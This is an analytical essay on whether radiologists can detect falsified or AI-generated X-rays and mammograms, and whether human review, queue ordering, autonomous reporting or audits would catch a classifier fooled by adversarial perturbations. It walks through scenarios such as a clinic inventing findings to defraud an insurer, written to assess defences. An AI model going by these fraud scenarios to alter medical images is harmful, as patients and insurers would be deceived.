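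Earlier X-rays would help a radiologist find a known nodule that a perturbation had made harder to see. But if a perturbation made a nodule seem to appear in a healthy lung, the earlier image would make it look like new disease. The radiologist also has the patient's history, which a perturbation cannot change, and a finding that does not fit the symptoms may lead to another scan.

Training could make radiologists either harder or easier to mislead. They know what real disease looks like, which should help them dismiss a meaningless pattern. But they also learn to act on faint differences that a beginner would miss, and a perturbation might imitate some of those.

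The small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues found would matter most for borderline images. Suppose a radiologist would report a doubtful shadow half the time, and a perturbation raised this to 52%, the rate in the study's weakest test. The perturbation would change about one reading in 50. This is only an illustration, since choosing between two copies of a photograph is a different task from reading an X-ray. A clinic that wanted a false positive for a particular patient would gain almost nothing from a shift that small, but it could often reverse an undefended classifier's answer.

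## How radiologists read degraded and falsified images

Several teams have tested radiologists on blurred, noisy or falsified images rather than adversarially perturbed ones. Researchers can use blur and noise to learn which details a radiologist needs, and falsified images to learn how readily radiologists accept invented content. The blur and noise experiments used mammograms, so they are only a rough guide to chest X-rays.

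### Blurred mammograms

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (2022), Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues used blur to test whether radiologists and neural networks rely on the same features. If blur removes a feature that a reader needs, the reader's answers should get worse.

Mathematically, an image is a sum of waves of light and dark. Long waves form broad shapes, such as the outline of a mass, while short ones form edges and specks. The researchers' filter multiplies the strength of each wave by

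$$M = \exp\left(\frac{-D^2}{2D_0^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the wave's frequency, in cycles per millimetre of breast, and $D_0$ sets the severity. With $D_0$ at one cycle per millimetre, a wave 2 millimetres long keeps 88% of its strength, a wave 1 millimetre long keeps 61%, and a wave half a millimetre long keeps 14%. The experiment used nine levels, from no filter at all to one with $D_0$ at a wavelength of 4 millimetres.

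Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and judged whether each of the 1,440 breasts contained cancer, which 62 did. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a randomly chosen level of degradation, because they might remember an exam they had already seen at another level. The researchers also trained five networks of the same design, which read every exam at all nine levels. A second network design led to the same conclusions.

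Each radiologist therefore read only about 80 exams at each level, with about seven cancers among them. A difference between two levels could arise because one set of exams was harder, or because some radiologists were quicker to suspect cancer. Makino and colleagues separated these influences with a statistical model. In this model, the probability that reader $r$ reports cancer in breast $n$ at blur level $s$ is

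$$p = \sigma\big(b_g + \mu^{(n)} + \gamma_{s,g} + \nu_{r,g}\big).$$

The logistic function, $\sigma$, turns a score into a probability, as in the linear classifier. The subscript $g$ stands for the type of finding. The term $b_g$ reflects how readily readers report cancer for that type, $\mu^{(n)}$ reflects how suspicious this breast looks, and $\nu_{r,g}$ reflects how far this reader differs from the others. The term $\gamma_{s,g}$ is the effect of the blur. If the other terms add up to 1, a blur effect of −1 lowers the probability of a cancer report from 73% to 50%.

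The researchers applied the model to both the radiologists' and the networks' answers. They also used it to simulate the readings the radiologists had not made, so they could measure how clearly each group's answers separated cancerous breasts from the rest.

Blur made both the radiologists and the networks worse at reading microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. The radiologists got steadily worse at telling breasts with cancer from those without as blur increased over the milder levels, but further blur did not make them any worse. The networks were little affected at first but kept getting worse at the most severe levels. On soft-tissue lesions (masses, asymmetries and distortions of the breast's structure), blur made the networks worse and barely affected the radiologists.

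This difference disappeared when Makino and colleagues pooled the two types of lesion. As a made-up example, suppose blur cuts the share of microcalcification cancers that radiologists find from 80% to 40%, but they still find 80% of soft-tissue cancers. The networks' share falls from 80% to 60% for both types. With equal numbers of each type, radiologists and networks both fall from 80% to 60% overall and look equally sensitive to blur. Statisticians call it Simpson's paradox when pooling hides or reverses a pattern within groups.

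The networks had trained only on sharp images, so they might have failed because blurred ones were unfamiliar. To check, the researchers trained new networks on images with the same blur as the test images. On soft-tissue lesions, these networks distinguished breasts with cancer from other breasts about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. Evidently the broad shapes contain enough information, and the original networks had come to depend on fine detail they didn't need. Training on blurred images helped much less with microcalcifications, because blur removes the specks themselves.

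Seven radiologists also drew boxes around the most suspicious areas in 120 exams. Blurring only the area outside the boxes worsened the networks' classification of soft-tissue lesions about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks were therefore using fine detail from parts of the breast that the radiologists had not marked.

These results help explain how a perturbation can change a classifier's answer without changing a radiologist's. If a network relies on fine texture far from the lesion, an attacker can alter that texture without changing the lesion. But Makino and colleagues tested the networks by removing detail, not by adding calculated detail as an attack would.

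The soft-tissue result also depends on very few cancers. The paper reports 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions, although its list adds up to 37, perhaps because the analysis left out breasts with both types of finding. With ten radiologists reading 30 lesions across nine levels, there were only about 33 readings per level, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in the radiologists' performance. Chest X-rays might show a similar split, since the edge of a pneumothorax is a fine line and a large pleural effusion is a broad shadow, but this experiment can't confirm it.

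### Motion, low dose and contrast

The blur in that experiment spread evenly in all directions, whereas a patient who moves during the exposure blurs the image along the direction of movement. *The impact of simulated motion blur on lesion detection performance* (Abdullah, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) simulated 0.7 and 1.5 millimetres of movement in mammograms. Seven observers, with an average of 15 years' experience, looked for lesions in 248 cases, half of them normal. They were significantly worse at detecting lesions when the images were blurred. For masses, the researchers found no difference between the two amounts of blur, but this does not show that masses were as easy to find in blurred images as in sharp ones.

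Movement of this size is also possible in a chest X-ray. The American guideline allows an exposure of up to 40 milliseconds, and a structure moving at 20 millimetres per second would travel 0.8 millimetres in that time.

Staff are supposed to repeat a blurred image, but they do not always see the blur. *Blurred digital mammography images* (Ma, Borgen and colleagues, 2017) examined this problem in the UK's breast screening programme, where staff may check new images on lower-resolution monitors than the radiologists use. Observers could detect simulated movement only when it reached about 0.4 millimetres. The researchers concluded that monitors with 2.3 megapixels or fewer are unsuitable for the check.

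People also disagree about which images are blurred. *Technical feasibility of automated blur detection in digital mammography* cites an average kappa of 0.26 for readers judging simulated motion blur, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The technologist's check is one of the protections of controlled capture, and these results suggest it misses some faults even when nobody is trying to hide them.

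A low dose also degrades an image by making it grainier. If $N$ X-ray photons reach a pixel on average, the count varies at random by about $\sqrt{N}$, so the noise relative to the signal is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Cutting the dose by 30% raises this relative noise by about 20%, and cutting it by 45% raises it by about 35%.

Boita, van Engen and colleagues (2021), in *How does image quality affect radiologists' perceived ability for image interpretation*, asked 15 breast radiologists from five countries how much degradation they would accept. The researchers took one view from each of 45 cases and made six progressively worse versions of it for each of five faults, including noise, lower resolution and altered contrast. The radiologists knew where any lesion was. For each fault, they viewed the original and the six versions in order and chose the worst one they would still be willing to interpret.

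The median radiologist accepted a 30% lower dose for calcifications and a 45% lower dose for soft tissue. (The paper's abstract says that radiologists tolerated noise better for calcifications, but its figures show the opposite.) Radiologists also accepted a greater loss of resolution for soft tissue. This fits the results of Makino and colleagues, since noise and blur hide small specks before they hide large shapes.

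The radiologists were much less willing to accept changes in contrast. For both kinds of case, the median choice went no further than the first of the six steps, whether the contrast went up or down. This may be partly because the original images already had very high contrast. Contrast depends on the manufacturer's processing, so ordinary differences between machines may cause problems for radiologists as well as classifiers.

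Asking radiologists whether an image is acceptable does not measure how accurately they read it. Boita and colleagues note that their radiologists were more confident about low doses than would be supported by an earlier study in which readers had to find the lesions themselves.

A radiologist who notices blur or noise can distrust the image and ask for another. A good falsified image gives no such warning.

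### Falsified mammograms and the classifier

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested a classifier and radiologists on falsified mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021). They trained a breast cancer classifier at the University of Pittsburgh, using 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women. Then they built two generative adversarial networks, the technique behind *CT-GAN*. One added signs of cancer to negative mammograms, and the other removed them from mammograms of women with cancer.

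The classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 on real test images. It correctly classified 44 of the 74 images with cancer and 319 of the 364 without. The researchers then tested it on falsified versions of the 363 images it had classified correctly.

| Original image | Correctly classified originals | Answer changed after falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, which the software removed | 44 | 42 (95.5%) |
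| No cancer, to which the software added it | 319 | 209 (65.5%) |
| Total | 363 | 251 (69.1%) |

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues count all 251 changes as wrong diagnoses. Although these diagnoses are wrong for the patient, they may be correct readings of the altered images. If the software has erased every sign of a tumour, a radiologist who sees only that image should also read it as negative. In the pneumothorax attack by Finlayson and colleagues, by contrast, the collapsed lung was still visible, but the classifier failed to report it.

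Another result supports this interpretation. When the researchers scored the classifier by what the falsified images were meant to show, its AUROC was 0.94, higher than on real images. The same answers would have an AUROC of 0.06 if they were scored by the patients' real diagnoses. The classifier may only have been responding to the new content, even though the lower score would make the attack look very effective.

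The experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. The radiologists in the study did not diagnose the falsified images, so nobody knows how often an expert would have agreed with the classifier. The software that made the fakes also trained against a network with almost the same structure as the classifier. Some of the software's changes may have exploited weaknesses in that structure, as an adversarial perturbation does, without looking like cancer to a person.

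The distinction affects the choice of defence, although the harm to a patient whose cancer goes unreported is the same. Adversarial training can't restore a lesion that has been removed from the image, but checking the image against a hash made at capture would still reveal the change.

### Diagnosing from an invented X-ray

In a larger study, Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues asked 17 radiologists from six countries for diagnoses before telling them that some images were fake. Half of the 264 X-rays were real. The study was published in *Radiology* in March 2026 as *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, and Neuroscience News reprints the abstract in *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*.

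In the first part, the radiologists rated the quality of 154 X-rays of various parts of the body and gave a diagnosis for each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can produce text and images, had generated 77 of them. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and fake images. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026), the radiologists were equally confident about both.

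A diagnosis of a fake image counts as accurate if the radiologist reports the finding the image was made to show. Diagnostic skill therefore offers little protection against fakes, because a radiologist who is good at recognizing fractures will also report a fabricated one.

*Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants* tested three radiologists on 200 images of infants' shinbones, half real and half synthetic. They were 92% accurate in saying whether an image showed a fracture that is a strong sign of abuse, but they could not reliably tell which images were real.

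After the radiologists had rated the quality of the GPT-4o images, Tordjman and colleagues asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated. The 41% is a share of radiologists, and each of the seven may have recognized many fakes or only a few. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* misreports the figure as the share of synthetic images that the radiologists identified, and also wrongly describes all 264 X-rays as synthetic.

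Even 41% may be too optimistic for a hospital, where nobody asks radiologists at the end of a shift whether the images looked unusual. The test also gave radiologists many chances to become suspicious, because half of the X-rays were fake.

The images also did not belong to any patient, so the radiologists had no history or earlier X-rays to compare them with. They were in much the same position as an insurer or a court that receives a single X-ray of a broken bone. The test is less relevant to cases where an intruder alters a hospital patient's image, which Mirsky and colleagues studied with CT scans.

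### Telling real images from fakes

Most of the other results come from asking radiologists whether an image is real. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues asked five breast radiologists, who could answer "real", "not real" or "unsure". The radiologists first looked at 100 images that they knew were real, then judged another 100 without being told that these were all real too. They accepted between 53% and 92% of the second set as real, so at least one radiologist did not accept nearly half of the genuine images.

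The radiologists next judged 436 images, half of them falsified. For training, the researchers showed them 100 sets of three pictures: a real mammogram, its falsified version, and the difference between the two. The researchers did not explain what to look for. The radiologists then judged 440 new images, again half falsified. The table gives the results before and after the training.

| Radiologist, with years of experience | Fakes recognized | Real images accepted | Overall accuracy |
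|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14 years) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 2 (13 years) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 3 (12 years) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 4 (7 years) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| 5 (under 1 year) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

Before training, the radiologists recognized between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The paper concludes that training showed promise, but average accuracy was 64% both before and after it. Only the third radiologist clearly improved. The second recognized more fakes afterwards but accepted fewer than half of the real images, which suggests this radiologist became more suspicious but no better at telling real images from fakes. The least experienced radiologist got worse at recognizing fakes. Different training might work better, since the radiologists only looked at examples in this session.

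In the second part of their study, Tordjman and colleagues told the 17 radiologists that some X-rays were synthetic and asked them to sort the GPT-4o images from the real ones. The radiologists were 75% accurate on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%.

The third part used 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, a Stanford model built to generate chest X-rays. Average accuracy was 70% (95% confidence interval, 62% to 78%). *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, gives 62% to 78% as the range of accuracy, but those figures more likely describe the uncertainty in the average than the lowest and highest individual scores.

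Years of experience made no difference to the scores, though specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. The fakes often looked too perfect, with overly symmetrical lungs, overly smooth bones, and unusually clean fractures that were often on only one side of the bone. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports a similar detection rate for another image generator, a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to radiology.

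A fake can also be harder to recognize in a small copy. In *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, radiologists were 71% accurate on chest X-rays of 512 × 512 pixels but no better than chance at 128 × 128. Results were mixed in the Pittsburgh study, where two radiologists also judged smaller versions of the mammograms before training. One recognized 61% of the fakes at the smaller size, up from 29% at the larger, while the other's rate fell from 51% to 31%.

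### Editing a real chest X-ray

Someone who wants to fake an illness can start from a real X-ray and ask a general-purpose image model to add the disease. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested this with newer models from OpenAI and Google. They took descriptions of four conditions, including pneumothorax and pneumonia, from real radiology reports. Each model made one set of X-rays from the descriptions alone and another by editing normal X-rays from people of similar age and the same sex.

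Four radiologists judged 1,600 images, of which 320 were real X-rays of patients with these conditions. Each image came with the patient's age, sex, disease and main finding, so the radiologists only had to decide whether it was real. They recognized as fake 56.1% of the X-rays generated from text and 34.0% of those made by editing real X-rays. The lowest rate was 30.2%, for X-rays edited by the OpenAI model. Editing keeps the real ribs, background and grain, so the model has less to generate.

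Fakes with a pneumothorax were the easiest to recognize overall, at 55.2%, perhaps because the models drew the thin line at the edge of the lung poorly. Judging from the paper's counts, one radiologist recognized about 12% of the edited X-rays and another about 51%.

The 75% that Tordjman and colleagues reported combines correct answers on real and fake images, so it is not directly comparable with these figures. The radiologists in the newer study correctly accepted 92.4% of the real X-rays and recognized 45.0% of all the fakes, an average of 68.7%. Comparing the two studies does not show that fakes have become harder to detect over time, because the radiologists, the images and the instructions all differed.

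Where fakes are rare, false alarms would be as much of a problem for radiologists as for automatic detectors. At the rates Wang and colleagues measured, if 10 of an insurer's 10,000 X-rays were fake, only about one in 170 of the images a radiologist flagged would be fake. The radiologists in the experiment may also have been unusually alert, since 80% of the images were synthetic.

Having a real X-ray for comparison helped the radiologists spot fakes. Each radiologist looked again at the edited X-rays they had accepted as real, this time with each one beside a real X-ray showing the same disease. They picked out the fake 79.1% of the time when OpenAI's model had made the edit and 84.4% of the time when Google's had. But they knew that exactly one image in each pair was fake, so guessing would have been right half the time.

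An insurer might instead have an earlier X-ray of the same patient. Comparing the two would expose many X-rays generated from text, since the ribs and spine would probably not match. But a clinic that edits the patient's own X-ray could preserve much of that anatomy. Wang and colleagues did not test whether an edited image would still match the patient's earlier ones.

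## Whether a radiologist would catch a classifier that has been fooled

An adversarial perturbation does not change the anatomy shown in an X-ray, so anyone who can read the image can still see what the classifier got wrong. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues made this point in the introduction to *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They suggested that an expert might easily catch such an attack, and that radiologists' routine reading therefore gives some protection. They did not test this idea, because their experiment used falsified mammograms.

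The argument assumes that someone qualified looks at the image before anyone acts on the classifier's answer, and then trusts their own reading. Whether this happens depends on what the classifier is used for. Suppose perturbations make the classifier miss one patient's pneumothorax (a hidden finding) and report a nodule in another patient's healthy lungs (an invented finding). The table shows who would probably be the first person able to notice each error.

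| Use of the classifier | Hidden pneumothorax | Invented nodule |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a radiologist | The radiologist, at the first reading | The radiologist, at the first reading |
| Ordering the queue of unread X-rays | The radiologist, perhaps too late | The radiologist, earlier than necessary |
| Reporting normal X-rays alone | The treating doctor, if the patient gets worse | The radiologist, who reads every X-ray the software does not clear |
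| Checking an insurance claim | The patient's doctor, when the insurer refuses to pay | An auditor, if anyone audits the claim |

### Advice to a radiologist

When a classifier only gives advice, a radiologist still looks at every image. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own correct judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

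| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time. But the table compares wrong suggestions only with correct ones, so part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. Choosing the neighbouring BI-RADS category is also a much smaller mistake than overlooking a collapsed lung.

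In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked without AI the first time and with made-up AI results the other three times. The researchers made 12 of the 90 results wrong, inventing eight findings and hiding four. The radiologists' false-positive rate rose when the AI was wrong, according to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*. The design is close to the case of the two patients, but six radiologists reading four X-rays with hidden findings produced only 24 such readings per session.

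Warning clinicians that a system is unreliable may not stop them from following its wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another 2026 review, cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, did so even after being warned.

Having people read the image before they see the AI's answer may help. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray reading, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall, and by 9.6 points among students, when the AI was wrong, and rose by 13.4 points overall when it was right. The harm was far smaller than the gaps in the mammography experiment, although the images, the readers and the comparison all differed. A hospital could withhold the classifier's answer until the radiologist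 has recorded their own, but it would lose some of the time that a draft report saves.

Experience seems to help, but the studies disagree about how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The very experienced mammogram readers, by contrast, were often misled. Some people make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in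 Radiology* calls algorithmic aversion. A radiologist who does this would be hard to mislead through the classifier but would also benefit little from it.

An invented nodule may be easier to catch than a hidden pneumothorax. If the software marks where it found the nodule, the radiologist can look there and see healthy lung. The software would not mark a hidden pneumothorax. In a workflow like the one in Mainz, the finding would be missing from the draft report, and the radiologist would have to notice it and add it unprompted.

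The first person to see the classifier's answer may not be a radiologist. Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England introduced chest X-ray software in May 2025 as a "second pair of eyes" for clinicians, including frontline staff, according to Digital Health's *AI chest X-ray software rolled out at Leeds Teaching Hospitals* (2025). The software returns results within minutes, so an emergency doctor could act on a wrong answer before a radiologist has reported the X-ray. That doctor would probably be less able than a radiologist to notice that the answer doesn't match the X-ray.

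### How planted errors differ from an attack

All these experiments used ordinary or planted errors, not adversarial perturbations, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks. They may understate the danger, because the AI was wrong often enough to give readers a chance to become suspicious, whereas an attack might cause a single wrong answer after months of good ones. The AI gave wrong answers 30% of the time in the main part of the mammography experiment and 13% of the time in the chest X-ray study.

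They could also overstate it. The ordinary mistakes of classifiers are usually on images that people find difficult too. In a British trial reported in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), most of the important findings that the software missed were subtle or overlapped with other structures. An attacker can make a classifier miss a large pneumothorax, which a radiologist would be much less likely to overlook. Automation bias would help the attacker most with borderline images, which Finlayson and colleagues expected fraudsters to choose.

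### The queue of unread X-rays

A classifier that orders the queue affects when a radiologist looks at an X-ray, so a hidden finding can do harm before anyone notices it. A press release from SimonMed (2026), a US chain of imaging centres, describes a study of more than 510,000 bone and joint X-rays from before and after the company introduced such a system. The average time to report an X-ray with a fracture fell from about two days to under eight hours, and reports on X-rays without a fracture also became faster. If an attacker hid a fracture from this system, the X-ray would lose its priority, and the patient might wait about as long as someone with a normal X-ray.

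The wait can be much longer elsewhere. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had been waiting more than 30 days for a report. A pneumothorax can become dangerous within hours, so with a wait that long, the patient's safety would depend on whether the doctor who requested the X-ray looked at it.

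If an attack makes the classifier report a nodule that isn't there, a healthy patient's X-ray moves to the front of the queue, where a radiologist can reject the finding. One such error delays the other patients by a few minutes. An attacker who faked findings on hundreds of X-rays could delay real emergencies, but staff would probably notice so many false alarms.

### Software that reports normal X-rays alone

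Some software can remove an X-ray from the radiologist's list. The best-known product, ChestLink from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, clears chest X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence. According to Sectra (2026), the Swedish company that bought Oxipit in April 2026, ChestLink was the first autonomous chest X-ray product to receive a Class IIb certificate, which allows sales throughout the European Economic Area. Class IIb is the European Union's second-highest risk class for medical devices. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* describes ChestLink's adoption at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year.

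The rules differ elsewhere. Nash and colleagues write that British law prohibits autonomous reporting because a human must sign the final report. In the United States, companies are developing software that drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to approve. In June 2026, the Food and Drug Administration gave one such product from Aidoc a "breakthrough" designation, which provides support during development but does not authorize sales (Aidoc, 2026). Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* describes another that radiologists use under a research protocol. The head of New York City's public hospitals wants to let AI read some images first, but he acknowledged a "regulatory challenge", according to Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*.

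*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Moscow study, also led by Vasilev, in which autonomous software sorted 54.8% of 575,549 screening X-rays as normal. Of the X-rays it cleared, 290 were abnormal, or about one in every 1,100. The review lists no false alarms, which is hard to believe for a programme of that size, so its accuracy figures need independent confirmation.

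Tuberculosis screening is probably the most widespread use of X-ray classifiers without a radiologist. The World Health Organization says software may replace human readers when screening people aged 15 and over, though it calls the evidence low-certainty. Six products had met its standards by 2025. Some of the places that need them have only one radiologist per million people, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *Unitaid and CHAI cut cost of AI screening software* (2026). Delft Imaging, one of the six suppliers, says its products, which include X-ray equipment, have helped screen 55 million people.

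In all these systems, a hidden finding is much more dangerous than an invented one. If ChestLink reports a nodule in a healthy lung, a radiologist still reads the X-ray. People who screen positive for tuberculosis should have a confirmatory test before treatment, according to a WHO announcement reprinted in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). But if the software misses a pneumothorax or tuberculosis, the patient may go home without any expert having seen the image, so the radiologist whom Zhou, Zuley and colleagues relied on may never get the chance to catch the error.

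Radiologists miss findings too. Vasilev and colleagues cite a Moscow study of 209,497 screening X-rays in which the false-negative rate was 0.04% for the software and 8.6% for radiologists. An ordinary patient might therefore be safer with the software, but that comparison does not cover attacks, in which someone chooses the patient and the finding.

Vasilev and colleagues also propose running two independent programs on every X-ray and deciding in the patient's favour when they disagree. An attacker would have to fool both programs to hide a finding. If the programs had different designs and training images, Bortsova and colleagues' results suggest that a perturbation that fooled one would often fail against the other. But inventing a finding would become easier, because fooling either program would be enough.

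### Insurance claims and drug trials

If a clinic fools an insurer's classifier, the radiologist who knows what the X-ray really shows may work for the clinic. Suppose the clinic makes the classifier report a nodule so that the insurer pays for a CT scan. The CT would show no nodule, but this would not look strange, because classifiers often raise false alarms. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, a 2026 study, tested three programs for detecting lung cancer and found between 0.065 and 0.147 false positives per examination, compared with 0.002 for the human first readers. An auditor who looked at the X-ray could see that it didn't match the classifier's report, unless the clinic had chosen an image with a doubtful shadow.

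An insurer that hid a finding to avoid paying would be more likely to get caught, because the patient's own doctor has seen the original X-ray and has a reason to object when the insurer refuses the claim.

A drug company that made software underestimate tumour growth would not face the same kind of objection. The doctors treating each trial patient might see a tumour growing, but each would know about only a few patients and might never see the software's measurements. The error might be discovered only if someone remeasured the scans or the drug did worse than expected in ordinary use. No reader study appears to have tested either of these uses.

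### Second readers, earlier images and follow-up

Double reading, in which two people read the same image, could catch an error that the first radiologist misses. It works best against an attack if the second reader does not see the classifier's answer, because otherwise the same wrong answer can mislead both readers.

The classifier can also act as the second reader, as in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024). If it runs only after a radiologist has written the report, an attack that hides a pneumothorax from it does not remove the pneumothorax from the report. The hospital loses only the chance to catch a mistake by the radiologist. An occasional disagreement with the software would not look suspicious, because radiologists also disagree with each other, on 1–3% of images in an everyday mix of cases according to earlier work the study cites.

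Earlier X-rays help catch a fooled classifier when the condition is a lasting one. If the classifier reported a large nodule last month but not today, software could automatically flag the change for a person to check. This would not work for a first visit, or for a pneumothorax that appeared overnight.

Symptoms may also reveal that the classifier was wrong. A patient with an untreated pneumothorax may become more breathless and get a second X-ray, which the attacker would have to alter as well. A hidden lung cancer might cause no symptoms for months, and treatment could be less effective by the time they appear.

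Hospitals can also monitor the classifier's error rate. This is harder when the software reports X-rays without a radiologist, because there are no radiologists' reports to compare with its output. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays it labels normal. They doubt that reports of harm would be enough, because staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

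The trial by Storey and colleagues gives an idea of what such a sample could detect. For a year, they ran commercial software on 63,083 chest X-rays from five British hospital sites without using the results in patients' care. The software classified 12,422 as normal, and experts later found 31 clinically significant misses among them. The published miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all the X-rays. Among those classified as normal, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400.

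Suppose radiologists check a random 5% of those 12,422 X-rays, or about 620. They would expect to find one or two ordinary misses. If an attacker had hidden a finding on $k$ other X-rays, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{k}.$$

The chance that the sample includes an altered X-ray is only 5% if a single patient is targeted. For 60 patients it is 95%, but the sample would contain only about three of the altered X-rays, and the hospital could easily attribute three extra misses to chance. For 600 patients, the sample would contain about 30, which would be hard to ignore. Monitoring can therefore reveal a widespread attack, while a targeted one is more likely to be discovered through the patient's own care. Invented findings would be harder to spot this way, because the software in the trial already called 80% of X-rays abnormal.

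Finding an error also does not show that someone caused it. Staff who rerun the classifier on the altered file will probably get the same wrong answer and blame the product. If the X-ray machine still holds the original image, they can run the classifier on that, and a different answer would be a reason to compare the two files.
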